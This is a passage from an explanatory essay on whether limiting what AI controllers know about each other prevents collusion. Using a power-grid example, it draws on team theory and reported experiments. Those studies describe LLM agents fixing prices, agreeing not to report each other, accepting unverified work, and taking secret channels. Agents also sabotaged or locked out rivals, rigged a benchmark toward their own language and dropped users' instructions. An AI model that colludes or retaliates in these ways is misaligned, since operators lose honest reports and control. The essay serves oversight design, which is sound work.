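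In their theory, collusion fails completely if either seller is short-sighted, yet the pair with only one short-sighted seller still charged 10% more than the competitive price. Part of the increase can occur without punishment, because when one seller charges more, the other's most profitable price for a single round also rises.

The test in which sellers had unequal data is the closest to an information restriction. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the seller that could not see its rival's prices settled at $1.60 and did not respond when the rival tried a higher price. The better-informed seller noticed that the other's price never changed and undercut it at $1.55. This could be the monitoring effect, since the uninformed seller couldn't see or punish a price cut. It also resembles the effect that Sugaya and Wolitzky describe, in which information about a rival makes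 betrayal more profitable.

Keppo and colleagues found that restricting one seller's data more than the other's can weaken collusion. They did not test pairs in which neither seller could see the other's prices, or in which both saw them late.

Pairing different algorithms kept prices from settling. The language model tried to hold a steady price, while the Q-learner kept changing its own. But the test lasted only 1,000 rounds, which gave the Q-learners little time to adjust to a new kind of partner. Their earlier training against each other counted as finished only once their preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds.

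Other differences gave less protection against collusion. A larger model paired with a smaller one took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two equal models, but reached almost the same price. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the difference in size stabilized collusion because the larger model set a price and the smaller one followed. The written reasoning makes this plausible, but the prices show only that the difference did little to prevent collusion.

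Adding a third seller raised the price to $2.00, which is exactly the most profitable joint price for three sellers under the researchers' demand formula. Prices were lower with four and five sellers. However, the table's percentages compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, and competition among five would lower the price to about $1.31. The five sellers charged about 15% more than that, so the table's 3% may overstate how completely their collusion failed.

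The researchers repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, which put them above even the price that would have maximized their joint profit. When one could not see the other's prices, they still charged 42% more than the competitive price. Withholding the data lowered the price by about as much as it had with the DeepSeek model, but left it much further above the competitive level. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the patient pair's price far more, almost to cost. But A and B's operators could not rely on such an instruction if training had given the controllers goals that conflicted with it.

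Keppo and colleagues also cite some evidence from a real market. A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the idea that different decision procedures make collusion harder, although a station without an algorithm might have kept prices down simply by continuing to compete.

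## What controllers need to know to coordinate usefully

Keeping controllers ignorant of each other could guard against collusion, but it may also make them worse at their work. Team theory, a branch of economics, offers a way to calculate how much worse. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, credits Jacob Marschak with introducing it in 1955, and Marschak and Roy Radner set it out in a 1972 book. A team in their sense is a group of decision-makers who share one goal but know different things and control different decisions. Members have no conflicts of interest, as the economist Theodore Groves points out, so the designer of a team doesn't have to give anyone a reason to cooperate.

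The designer knows how likely each state of the world is and what each member will see in it. The designer chooses a rule for every member in advance, so that their decisions together produce the best result on average. Extra information is worth however much it improves that average, and the designer can weigh this improvement against the drawbacks of sending the information. For A and B's operators, those drawbacks would include any added risk of collusion.

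### One bit between two backup plants

Suppose A serves the north of the region and B the south, and each has one backup plant. Demand in each half is equally likely to be high or low, independently of the other half. Exactly one backup plant should start if demand is high in one or both halves, and neither should start otherwise. For now, assume both controllers want only to achieve this.

If neither controller knows the other's demand, the best rules succeed in three cases out of four. For example, if each starts its plant when its own demand is high, they fail only when demand is high in both halves. No pair of rules does better, because succeeding in the other three cases guarantees failure in that one. To succeed when both halves are low, neither controller may start its plant on a low reading. To succeed when only one half is high, each must then start its plant on a high reading, so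 both plants start when both readings are high.

Now suppose A sends B one bit indicating whether demand in the north is high. A still starts its plant when its own demand is high, but B starts its plant only if demand is high in the south and low in the north. The controllers then succeed in all four cases.

| Demand in the north (A) | Demand in the south (B) | Backup plants needed | Plants started without sharing | Plants started with one bit |
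|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | none | none | none |
| low | high | one | B's | B's |
| high | low | one | A's | A's |
| high | high | one | both | A's |

The value of sharing the bit depends on how serious the failures are without it. Starting too few plants may cause a blackout, but the rules without sharing never start too few. Their only error is starting one plant too many, which happens in a quarter of cases, so operators who withheld the bit would waste some fuel.

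B doesn't need A's detailed readings either. A might measure demand in a hundred towns, but B's decision depends only on whether the total is high. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes such a summary as a compressed measurement that still allows the best decisions. Operators who knew which summary was sufficient could withhold everything else without worsening coordination.

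Good rules can also replace some information sharing. Arrow studies managers who each hold one ingredient of a joint product and know only their own stock. The product needs equal amounts of every ingredient, so anything a manager contributes beyond the smallest contribution is wasted. With full information, every manager would contribute an amount equal to the smallest stock. Without it, the best rule is for each manager to contribute their whole stock up to a common ceiling that the designer sets in advance.

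Suppose there are two ingredients and each stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A unit of the product is worth 1, and a unit of either ingredient is worth 0.25 in other uses. Arrow's formula then gives a ceiling of 0.5. Without communicating, the managers get five eighths of what they would gain from joint production with full information.

### Knowing the partner's rule

The bit helps B only if B also knows what A does with its own plant. The same message would work equally well with a different pair of rules, in which A never starts its plant and B starts its own if demand is high in either half. If B follows this second arrangement while A follows the first, both plants start whenever demand is high in the north. If A follows the second and B the first, neither plant starts in those cases. Either way they succeed in only half the cases, fewer than the three in four they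 could manage with no message.

A new channel may also fail to help because neither controller can improve the result alone. Suppose A always starts its plant and B never does, which is one of the best arrangements without sharing. When the bit becomes available, neither controller can do better by changing its rule while the other keeps its own. They succeed in all four cases only if both change together.

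Somebody therefore has to know both rules. In team theory, the designer chooses them jointly, and A and B could follow their instructions without knowing why they fit together. But operators use AI systems partly because they cannot write down a rule for every situation. Controllers that learn while operating, or that face something the operators did not foresee, have to predict for themselves what the others will do.

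B would not need to know A's rule if A sent a second bit showing whether it had started its plant. B would then start its own plant whenever demand was high in either half and A's plant was off. This works with both arrangements above, though B has to wait for A to act. It replaces some transparency with monitoring of one action.

Messages between current AI agents do not reliably provide this kind of knowledge. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code, and the agents could message each other at any time. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features.

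Messages substantially reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. The agents were often wrong about their partner's plans and sometimes broke explicit promises. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Routine conduct and the response to a breach

A's rule for its backup plant is part of its decision procedure, so telling B about it increases transparency. But the rule alone gives B no reason to stay silent in the reporting game. To have a reason, B would have to know what A would do if B were about to report A, and the rule only shows how demand determines when A starts the plant.

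Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about undetectable deviations suggests that the separation could work, though they do not discuss routine conduct separately. Suppose each controller sees only the other's routine rule, and that rule does not reveal whether the other would report a breach or stay silent. Either controller could then switch to reporting without being detected, so programs that read only these rules could not sustain mutual silence in a single round.

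The separation is harder to achieve in a real controller. One neural network might produce both the plant starts and the reports, so giving B its weights would reveal both. Operators could instead publish a separate description of A's routine conduct and check that A follows it. Two copies of one model might still predict each other's reports, even if the description left out how they report.

Some responses to breaches are also part of routine work. If one of B's plants fails, B needs to know whether A will cover the shortfall. But A may be unable to tell a plant that B has deliberately held back from one that has broken down. A's rule for breakdowns would then also apply to this kind of breach, and operators could hardly hide that rule from B without making the network less safe.

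A controller can use its routine conduct to punish its partner. If B reported A, A might send less power south the next time B ran short. A published rule that depends only on current demand would prevent this, but it would also prevent useful adjustments, such as allowing for forecasts from B that are usually too high. The more a controller's routine conduct depends on its partner's past actions, the less operators can reveal about that conduct without also revealing something about how the controller responds to those actions.

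### Planning for controllers that cannot pool what they see

Operators could avoid some of these problems by working out both controllers' rules themselves. This is easy for two backup plants on one evening, but extremely hard when the controllers act repeatedly on separate observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves how hard it is. The result dates back to at least 2002, since *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) cites a version from that year.

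If a single controller sees the exact state of the network, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. If several controllers see the network imperfectly but share every observation, they can plan as a single controller. In that case, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, so a slightly larger problem may take twice as long to solve.

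Finding the best rules is much harder for two or more controllers with separate observations. Bernstein and colleagues prove that no method can do it in polynomial time in every case. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The number of rules a controller could follow grows very quickly with the number of days. Suppose each controller sees high or low demand every day, then decides whether to start its plant based on everything it has seen so far. For one day, it has four possible rules. For two days it has 64, because a rule must cover two possible histories on the first day and four on the second. For four days it has over a billion, and for five days about 4.6 billion billion.

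A single planner has just as many rules to choose from, but it can simplify the search by summarising everything it has seen as a set of probabilities about the current state of the network, then finding the best action for each summary. B cannot do this alone, because its best action also depends on what A has seen and how A will respond to it. Anyone planning for both controllers therefore has to fit their two complete rules together.

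The proof uses a puzzle about covering a grid with square tiles, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position. The agents lose if they name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring positions. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of never losing only if both have worked out the same correct tiling of the whole grid.

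Describing the positions takes few steps even if the grid is very large. Eighty coin tosses are enough for the environment to pick two positions on a grid with about a million squares on each side. The agents' rules must cover about a trillion squares. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would only need two tiles that satisfied the conditions for those positions.

Bernstein and colleagues show that planning is just as hard for three controllers whose observations would together reveal the exact state, if the controllers cannot share them. The difficulty therefore comes from keeping the observations separate.

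These results concern perfect plans in the worst case, but real operators can often accept imperfect ones. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes of problem, some of which a computer can solve in polynomial time. It also finds that adding communication can improve performance but does not change the worst-case difficulty of any class it considers. Agents with a communication channel may still have to plan what to send and when, which they would not have to do if their observations were shared automatically.

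Sharing information can help even if it is slightly late. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing (2023)* proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that share information one step late can learn nearly optimal rules in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than polynomial time but far more slowly than exponential time. Operators might therefore be able to delay the data a little without making planning much harder. But such a short delay would do almost nothing to stop patient controllers from punishing each other.

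Separation may also hurt useful coordination more than it hurts collusion. Running a power network well requires different actions in many situations, whereas staying silent about a partner's breaches is the same simple action every time. Controllers that could not work out a good joint plan for the plants might still easily agree to stay silent.

### Agents that did not know about each other

Ignorance can also lead to conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one piece of software. Each had instructions to translate it into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran each model 120 times, for four hours each time.

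All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work more and more aggressively. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out. The agents reached truces after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

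The experiment does not isolate the effect of ignorance, because Anthropic reports no comparison with agents that knew about each other from the start. Incompatible instructions might have caused a fight anyway. Ignorance alone also did not determine how the runs ended, since the outcomes differed between models. But the truces depended on the agents learning what the others were trying to do, which is some evidence that they would have fought less if they had known earlier.

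A truce between agents doesn't always serve their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three languages against each other and keep the fastest. The agent using Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. Stopping the sabotage was clearly useful, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to follow.

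In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had no way to coordinate flooded a shared system with requests, though it could run only a limited number of jobs. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

Agents that could communicate also did not always share the right facts. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts that only individual members knew pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In team theory, the designer can decide what each member passes on, but these agents had to judge for themselves what the others needed to know.

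In a simulated market, however, Claude agents colluded with very little information. Three to eight sellers each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Knowing who the other agents are and what they want might have prevented the fight over the software, but the sellers started with that knowledge and used it to collude.

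Anderson describes a similar tension in training in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents helped make them defer to the group in the Hugging Face incident. But training agents to resist others can also go wrong. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending business.

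### Private information and failed bargains

Team theory stops applying once the controllers' goals differ. In the one-bit example, A might have the goal of limiting wear on its plant, so it might report that northern demand was low when that demand was high, and leave its plant off. If southern demand was also high, B would start its plant and A's plant would avoid the wear. If southern demand was low, neither controller would start a plant and the north might lose power.

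Controllers with different goals may have to bargain, and private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both. Suppose A and B now work for different companies and are dividing a fuel delivery worth 10. A makes one final offer. If B refuses, A gets nothing and B uses its own reserve, which is worth either 2 or 6. Only B knows which, but A puts the chance of 6 at one in four.

If A offers 6, B always accepts and A keeps 4. If A offers 2, B accepts three times in four and A keeps 8 each time, for an average of 6. A therefore offers 2, and the deal fails one time in four, although a split of 7 for B and 3 for A would have left both better off. B cannot fix this by announcing that its reserve is worth 6, because it would have a reason to say so even if it were false. A verified reading of the reserve would let A make an acceptable offer every time, without revealing anything about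 how B makes decisions.

Facts about reserves may not be enough for controllers to coordinate. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even very capable systems may fail to agree because they start with different beliefs about each other. For example, one may take the other's threat for a bluff when the other means to carry it out. They may also have incompatible standards of fairness, and a system might be committed to rejecting offers it considers unfair so that others cannot exploit it.

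Torges has no experiments with AI systems to support these arguments, but he points to some evidence from people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers usually fell between 42% and 48% among Western university students, while averages across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies of games between people from different cultures also found less cooperation than within one culture, though Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

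To avoid a failed bargain of this kind, A would need to know which offers B would reject and which threats B would carry out. This knowledge of how B responds to conduct it dislikes could also help A predict how B would respond to a report. In this case, useful coordination and collusion may depend on the same part of a controller's decision procedure. Operators could instead have a mediator set the terms, so that neither controller had to predict the other's refusals.

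Torges also expects systems from independent developers to be more likely to clash, because each has learned to deal with different partners. He suggests that developers agree on features of training, such as the rewards and the learning environment, to make their systems compatible. If operators instead chose different models for A and B to reduce the correlation between them, they might get less collusion but also more failed bargains.

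## Ways of restricting information and what each one costs

Operators could restrict what controllers learn in several ways, but each prevents only some ways of colluding. Most of the measures below appear in a survey by Idowu and colleagues, which draws them from competition policy and earlier research but does not test them. They consider lost efficiency the main difficulty. They also expect that no design will work everywhere, since one that prevents price-fixing in a simulated market might be useless or harmful among robots that are meant to cooperate.

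In the table, "retaliation" means reporting a partner because it reported first.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves possible | Useful coordination it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different views of the world | retaliation, if betrayals show only in the withheld data | collusion between copies or through readable code | decisions that depend on conditions elsewhere |
| Delayed or combined reports | prompt retaliation against a particular controller | retaliation by patient controllers, collusion between copies | quick help when a partner's plant fails |
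| Changing identities | retaliation against a particular controller | retaliation against everyone, habits that need no particular partner | allowances for a partner's known errors |
| Limited memory and restarts | retaliation, habits learned on the job | collusion between copies or through readable code | learning from experience |
| World data only | collusion through readable code | retaliation, collusion between copies | predicting a partner in unforeseen situations |
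| Varied models | collusion between copies | retaliation, habits that rewards teach to any model | shared conventions, easier bargaining |
| Private recommendations from a mediator | collusion that needs direct contact | collusion between copies, retaliation for visible betrayals | fast decisions, use of knowledge the mediator lacks |

### Different views of the world

Idowu and colleagues suggest giving each agent a different, partly overlapping view of the situation. If B sees something unexpected, A may have broken their agreement or just had different information. Suppose the operators order B to raise its output. B could check whether rising demand explained the order if it saw the whole region, but if it sees only the south, it may wrongly suspect that A has reported it, or miss a report that A did make.

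This protection disappears if the operators visibly penalize any controller that its partner reports. It also does not work against copies of one model or controllers that can read each other's code, because they can decide to stay silent without any demand data. Useful coordination would suffer more, since the controllers in the one-bit example failed in a quarter of cases when they could not share that data.

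Operators could also limit what a controller learns during training. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed this for superintelligent systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Developers would first produce a system that can learn but knows as little as possible, then teach it only the audited knowledge that one specialty needs. Drexler was concerned with AI systems that form far-reaching plans of their own, not with collusion, but a power controller trained this way might learn about turbines and weather without learning that other controllers exist.

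Drexler acknowledges that a system may infer things nobody taught it, and that how much it infers can be extremely hard to judge when the material is everyday knowledge about the world. A more practical obstacle is that a controller built on a language model has already learned about cartels and the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training text, so its operators can limit only what it learns afterward.

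### Delayed or combined reports

Idowu and colleagues also propose that agents see one another's actions only after a delay, or only as totals. Patient controllers could retaliate even after years, as the earlier calculation showed, but a demand reading may be useless within an hour. If operators delayed everything, they would lose useful coordination even with delays far too short to prevent collusion. They would do better to share demand data immediately and delay only the records of what each controller did.

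Showing controllers only their total output hides little when there are two of them, but more in a large group. Suppose ten controllers produce equal amounts and one cuts its output by 10%. After subtracting its own share, each of the others sees a drop of only about 1.1%, which could easily be normal variation. But the total hides a genuine breakdown just as well, so the neighbours may not know where power is short. The operators could announce breakdowns separately, though they would first have to find out about them.

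### A message limit that also blocked honest checking

Operators could also limit how much controllers can tell each other. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment with such a limit. In each of ten rounds, paired agents completed a task, such as testing code or searching a database, and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving a complete log of the tools the partner had used and the results.

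According to Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują*, a Polish press report on the study, the logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most about 1,000 per round. The complete log therefore never arrived, and the rules allowed only a verdict of rejection.

The agents received 10 points for every verdict that matched the truth. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reused the game and worked out what this reward encourages. If a partner's work is correct 87% of the time, accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it earns 1.3. The agents also learned after each round whether their verdicts had been right, so an agent that obeyed the rule was repeatedly told it had made a mistake.

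Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once in 93.6% of the sequences. Rzeczpospolita reports that they did so in 66% of all rounds, and that this became the settled pattern in 79% of sequences. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually agreed openly to do this. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent often started and the other followed once it saw the reward, while Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same decision separately.

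Shi and colleagues call this collusion, but the 94% figure is weak evidence about controllers that can check each other honestly. The limit made honest checking impossible, and an agent that obeyed the rule had to reject good work round after round, which would have helped no one. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, calls accepting a summary in this game "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed". According to Rzeczpospolita, joint acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when the researchers rewarded acceptance itself instead of correct verdicts, so the agents were not simply chasing points.

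The 94% figure also doesn't show how much of the rule-breaking the limit caused, because it includes no comparison with agents that can send the whole log. Luo and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.6-27B, both ways on the same ten sequences of tasks. Under the limit, the model accepted work without the log in 72.5% of its verdicts. When the log could fit, it still did so in 47.5%, or 35% if a log counts as delivered even with formatting changes. The limit therefore explains much of this model's rule-breaking, but not all of it.

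Lifting the limit did little to stop the agents from accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues' figures imply that the agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces under the limit and 18 of 26 without it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the agents often failed to check work properly even when they could.

Cahyono found a much larger effect with three other models. Each pair first played under the limit until each agent had accepted the other's unverified work twice. Cahyono then announced that complete logs would now fit, and planted faults in one agent's work. The partner accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The planted faults may have been easier to spot than the natural mistakes in Luo and colleagues' experiment, and the announcement reminded the agents of the logs.

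A and B's operators want each controller to report the other's breaches. If a restriction hides so much that neither controller can recognize a breach, the operators lose that check. Idowu and colleagues similarly warn that limits on communication could make offers of immunity less effective if agents cannot easily report collusion.

### Limited memory and restarts

A controller that remembers nothing cannot retaliate. Drexler proposes starting a system from the same saved state for every task, so it carries nothing over from earlier tasks. This also makes its behaviour more consistent and easier to debug.

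There is some evidence that deleting agents' memory can stop them from colluding. Rzeczpospolita reports that this eliminated joint rule-breaking in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Cahyono studied it in more detail, using 45 saved histories (15 per model) in which agents were already colluding. Each history could be continued under different conditions, which made the comparisons unusually direct.

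The agents kept colluding after they were told that the reward had stopped, accepting each other's unverified work in 56% of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped both agents' memories, joint acceptance ended in every history. The next table shows what happened when Cahyono stopped the reward without telling the agents and removed only part of their memory.

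| What the agents lost | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| past messages | 0% | 45% | 100% |
| private reflections | 66% | 90% | 100% |
| reasons for past verdicts | 26% | 100% | 99% |
| everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The part of memory that mattered differed between models. Operators who wanted to erase only the harmful part would have to identify it for each model, and for DeepSeek no single part was enough.

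Even erasing all of the agents' memories may not stop collusion for long if the incentive remains. When the reward stayed in place, pairs that had lost all their memories colluded again within five rounds in 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6 Luna, 4 of 15 for Gemini and all 15 for DeepSeek. Restarts would therefore have to be frequent. Luo and colleagues' agents never accepted work without the log in the first round, so restarting after every round would have kept the habit from forming, while restarting every ten rounds would have left plenty of time for it to form.

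Restarting controllers from a saved state doesn't weaken collusion that depends on their being alike. If anything, two copies of one model are more alike after returning to the same state than after having different experiences. But if the controllers know when the next restart will come, they know which round of their dealings is the last, so they can't rely on the threat of retaliation to sustain collusion.

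Controllers that can't keep memories stop learning from experience. For example, controller A could no longer remember that controller B's forecasts are too high on windy days. As a partial remedy, Drexler suggests that a system store useful results in a separate catalogue, in a compact, standard form. The operators could let A save a correction to B's forecasts but not a record of who reported whom.

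Drexler writes in the 2015 report that "these techniques cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because people could combine narrow, restricted systems into one with broad and effectively unrestricted abilities.

Training may sometimes make it unnecessary to restrict memory. Luo and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.6-27B during training for basing its verdicts on the log. Joint acceptance without the log fell from 65% of rounds to 1%, even though the agents kept their memory, and success on the tasks barely changed. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. But the method requires a program that can check whether the evidence arrived. It would be harder to apply to A and B, because when a controller keeps quiet about a breach, there is no missing document for the program to detect.

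### Changing identities and partners

Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents names that change over time and moving them between groups. A controller that doesn't know which other controller reported it can't single that one out for retaliation. But it could still report every controller it meets afterwards. If others did the same, the reporting might eventually reach the controller that started it, so fear of this could keep all of them silent.

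New names would not help with A and B, since each has only one possible partner. In a larger network, the data may reveal which controller is which. If only one controller runs offshore wind farms, its output will follow the wind at sea whatever its name.

Cahyono's results also suggest that some collusion doesn't depend on a particular partner. Wiping one agent's memory effectively replaced it with a newcomer. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The GPT-6 Luna rate stayed at 73% even when the agent was told that its partner was new.

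While the reward was still in place, GPT-6 Luna pairs with one experienced agent colluded again within five rounds in half of the runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. Moving experienced controllers between groups could bring collusion into new groups sooner. Outsiders in this game often joined the cartel, although Idowu and colleagues hope that a steady stream of outsiders will disrupt one.

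Changing names also makes it harder for controllers to take one another's habits into account. It could undermine penalties too, since Idowu and colleagues point out that the threat of a sanction has little effect on an agent that can shed its history. The operators could avoid this by keeping a private list of which controller uses each name. The names would then protect controllers that report others without letting any of them escape responsibility.

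### World data without access to decision procedures

The operators could let A and B exchange facts about demand, broken lines and plant failures while hiding each controller's code, weights and instructions from the other. This would prevent collusion that depends on reading code, but controllers that can see each other's actions could still retaliate, and copies of one model could still predict each other.

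A published description of how the controllers normally behave can substitute for much of the information the operators withhold, but it is less useful when something unexpected happens or the two controllers have to bargain.

The operators could enforce the separation by replacing free conversation with fixed forms. Idowu and colleagues recommend limiting messages to information that the task requires, and Drexler describes specialist systems that exchange only formal data from their own field, such as engineering specifications. But permitted messages can still carry hidden content that an overseer may miss. Fixed forms also have no place to describe a problem that their designers did not foresee.

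Restricting one channel gives less protection if the controllers will accept another. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered 12 language models a private channel to use with one other player in a game, and told them it was secret and unfair to the rest. Ten models accepted every time, often while acknowledging the unfairness. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

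When the offer described the same channel neutrally, the two models that had refused it became more willing, with Qwen2.5-72B accepting 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, none of the eight larger models accepted more than 3% of the time, but three of the four small models still usually accepted.

The researchers then had four small models use the channel in a bluffing game where players can challenge each other's claims. Before they had the channel, allied players challenged almost 98% of the claims they could. Afterwards they challenged about 31%, and their average score roughly tripled. Nearly three quarters of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other, which is close to A and B promising not to report each other.

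These acceptance rates may overstate the danger for controllers. The agents were playing competitive games, most had instructions to maximize their points, and the standard offer came from the game's designer, which may have made it look legitimate. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel 52% of the time, down from 100%, but most of the other models that had accepted it still did so nearly every time.

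Operators could make controllers less likely to accept private channels by telling them plainly that such channels are forbidden and why. But someone who wanted the controllers to collude would be unlikely to include that warning. Zeng and Rudzicz therefore recommend testing models with neutral descriptions as well as openly unfair ones.

### Varied models

Idowu and colleagues recommend using agents from different developers, with different designs and training, because copies are more likely to settle on the same focal point. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies how two sellers can collude more easily when both leave pricing to the same model.

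Using a variety of models gives less protection against habits that many models learn from the same rewards. Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a newcomer based on a different model and kept the same reward. Collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, but the rate depended heavily on which model joined. Beside an experienced GPT-6 Luna agent, collusion returned in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer, 6 of 15 with a Gemini newcomer, and half of the runs with a newcomer also based on GPT-6 Luna. Bringing in a different model could therefore make collusion either more or less likely to return.

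Choosing the right model might help more than mixing models. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on ten sequences, joint acceptance ranged from 14% of rounds for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the tasks but colluded in 82% of rounds, so operators can't assume that a more competent model will be safer.

Mixing models may also lead to more failed bargains, though it partly protects operators against a fault shared by every copy of one model.

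### A mediator that sends private recommendations

The operators could collect what A and B know and tell each controller what to do, instead of letting the two share information. The game theorist Robert Aumann described the relevant idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player only its own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey.

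Suppose the region needs extra power, and A and B each decide whether to run a backup plant or rest it. If both run their plants, they share the load. If one rests, the other carries the whole load. If both rest, there is a blackout and the operators penalize both controllers. The payoffs again measure how well each controller achieves its own goals, with A's payoff first.

| | B runs | B rests |
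|---|---|---|
| **A runs** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A rests** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each controller does best when it rests and the other runs. If neither knows what the other will do, they may both choose at random. In the equilibrium where they do, each runs its plant two thirds of the time and earns about 4.7 on average. One time in nine, both rest and the region has a blackout.

Now suppose a mediator picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both run, only A runs, or only B runs. If A is told to rest, it can infer that B was told to run, so A gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If A is told to run, B is equally likely to be running or resting, so A gets an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by running and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by resting. Obeying is better in both cases, and the same holds for B. Each earns 5 on average, and there is never a blackout.

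This useful coordination is possible only because the recommendations are private. A would rest and earn 7 instead of 6 if it knew that the mediator had told both controllers to run.

If the mediator chose the two one-sided combinations equally often, it could tell both controllers to run up to half of the time, raising the average payoff to as much as 5.25. Above that limit, a controller told to run would gain by resting, because its partner would be likely enough to be running too.

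In a single round of the reporting game, a mediator's recommendations alone cannot keep the controllers silent. Whatever B does, A's payoff is 1 higher if it reports than if it follows advice to stay silent, so mutual reporting is the only correlated equilibrium. The operators could therefore use a mediator to run the plants without giving the controllers a new way to collude in that round.

This changes if the mediator can act on the controllers' behalf. Suppose it stays silent for both controllers if both let it decide, but reports for a controller if only that one lets it decide. If both let it decide, each gets 2. If A instead decides for itself and reports, the mediator reports for B, and A gets 0. This would make collusion stable, so the mediator should only be able to advise.

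A mediator that only advises reduces the controllers' need to share data or predict each other. It does not stop copies of one model from reasoning alike, or a controller from retaliating when it can see that its partner has reported it. Collecting data and sending advice also takes time, and the mediator cannot use anything the controllers fail to pass on. Either controller might lie to spare its plant, so the mediator would need readings from meters that the controllers cannot alter.

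Somebody would also have to oversee the mediator, since it would have more information than either controller. In their survey, Idowu and colleagues recommend separating those who run a system from those who oversee it, and using outside auditors. The people who profit from running the plants at low cost should therefore not choose the mediator's rule. Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating overseers, because regulators who deal with the same industry for years can come to share its assumptions.

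If the controllers had to make thousands of decisions a day, people could not write every recommendation themselves, so a human-run mediator would in practice be software that people set up and check. If that software were another capable AI system, it would be a third controller with goals that its operators might not know, and it might collude with A and B. The backup-plant game needs only a short program that picks among three combinations. Auditors could read the program and check from its records that it picked each combination about a third of the time. They would have to keep those records from A and B, because a controller that knew its partner's past recommendations could tell whether the partner had followed them.

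## Whether restrictions would hold against systems more capable than people

Operators who restrict information rely on foreseeing how the controllers would respond, which they may not be able to do if the controllers reason much better than people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people could still design groups of such systems in which collusion fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the systems would collude anyway.

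### Many systems with small jobs

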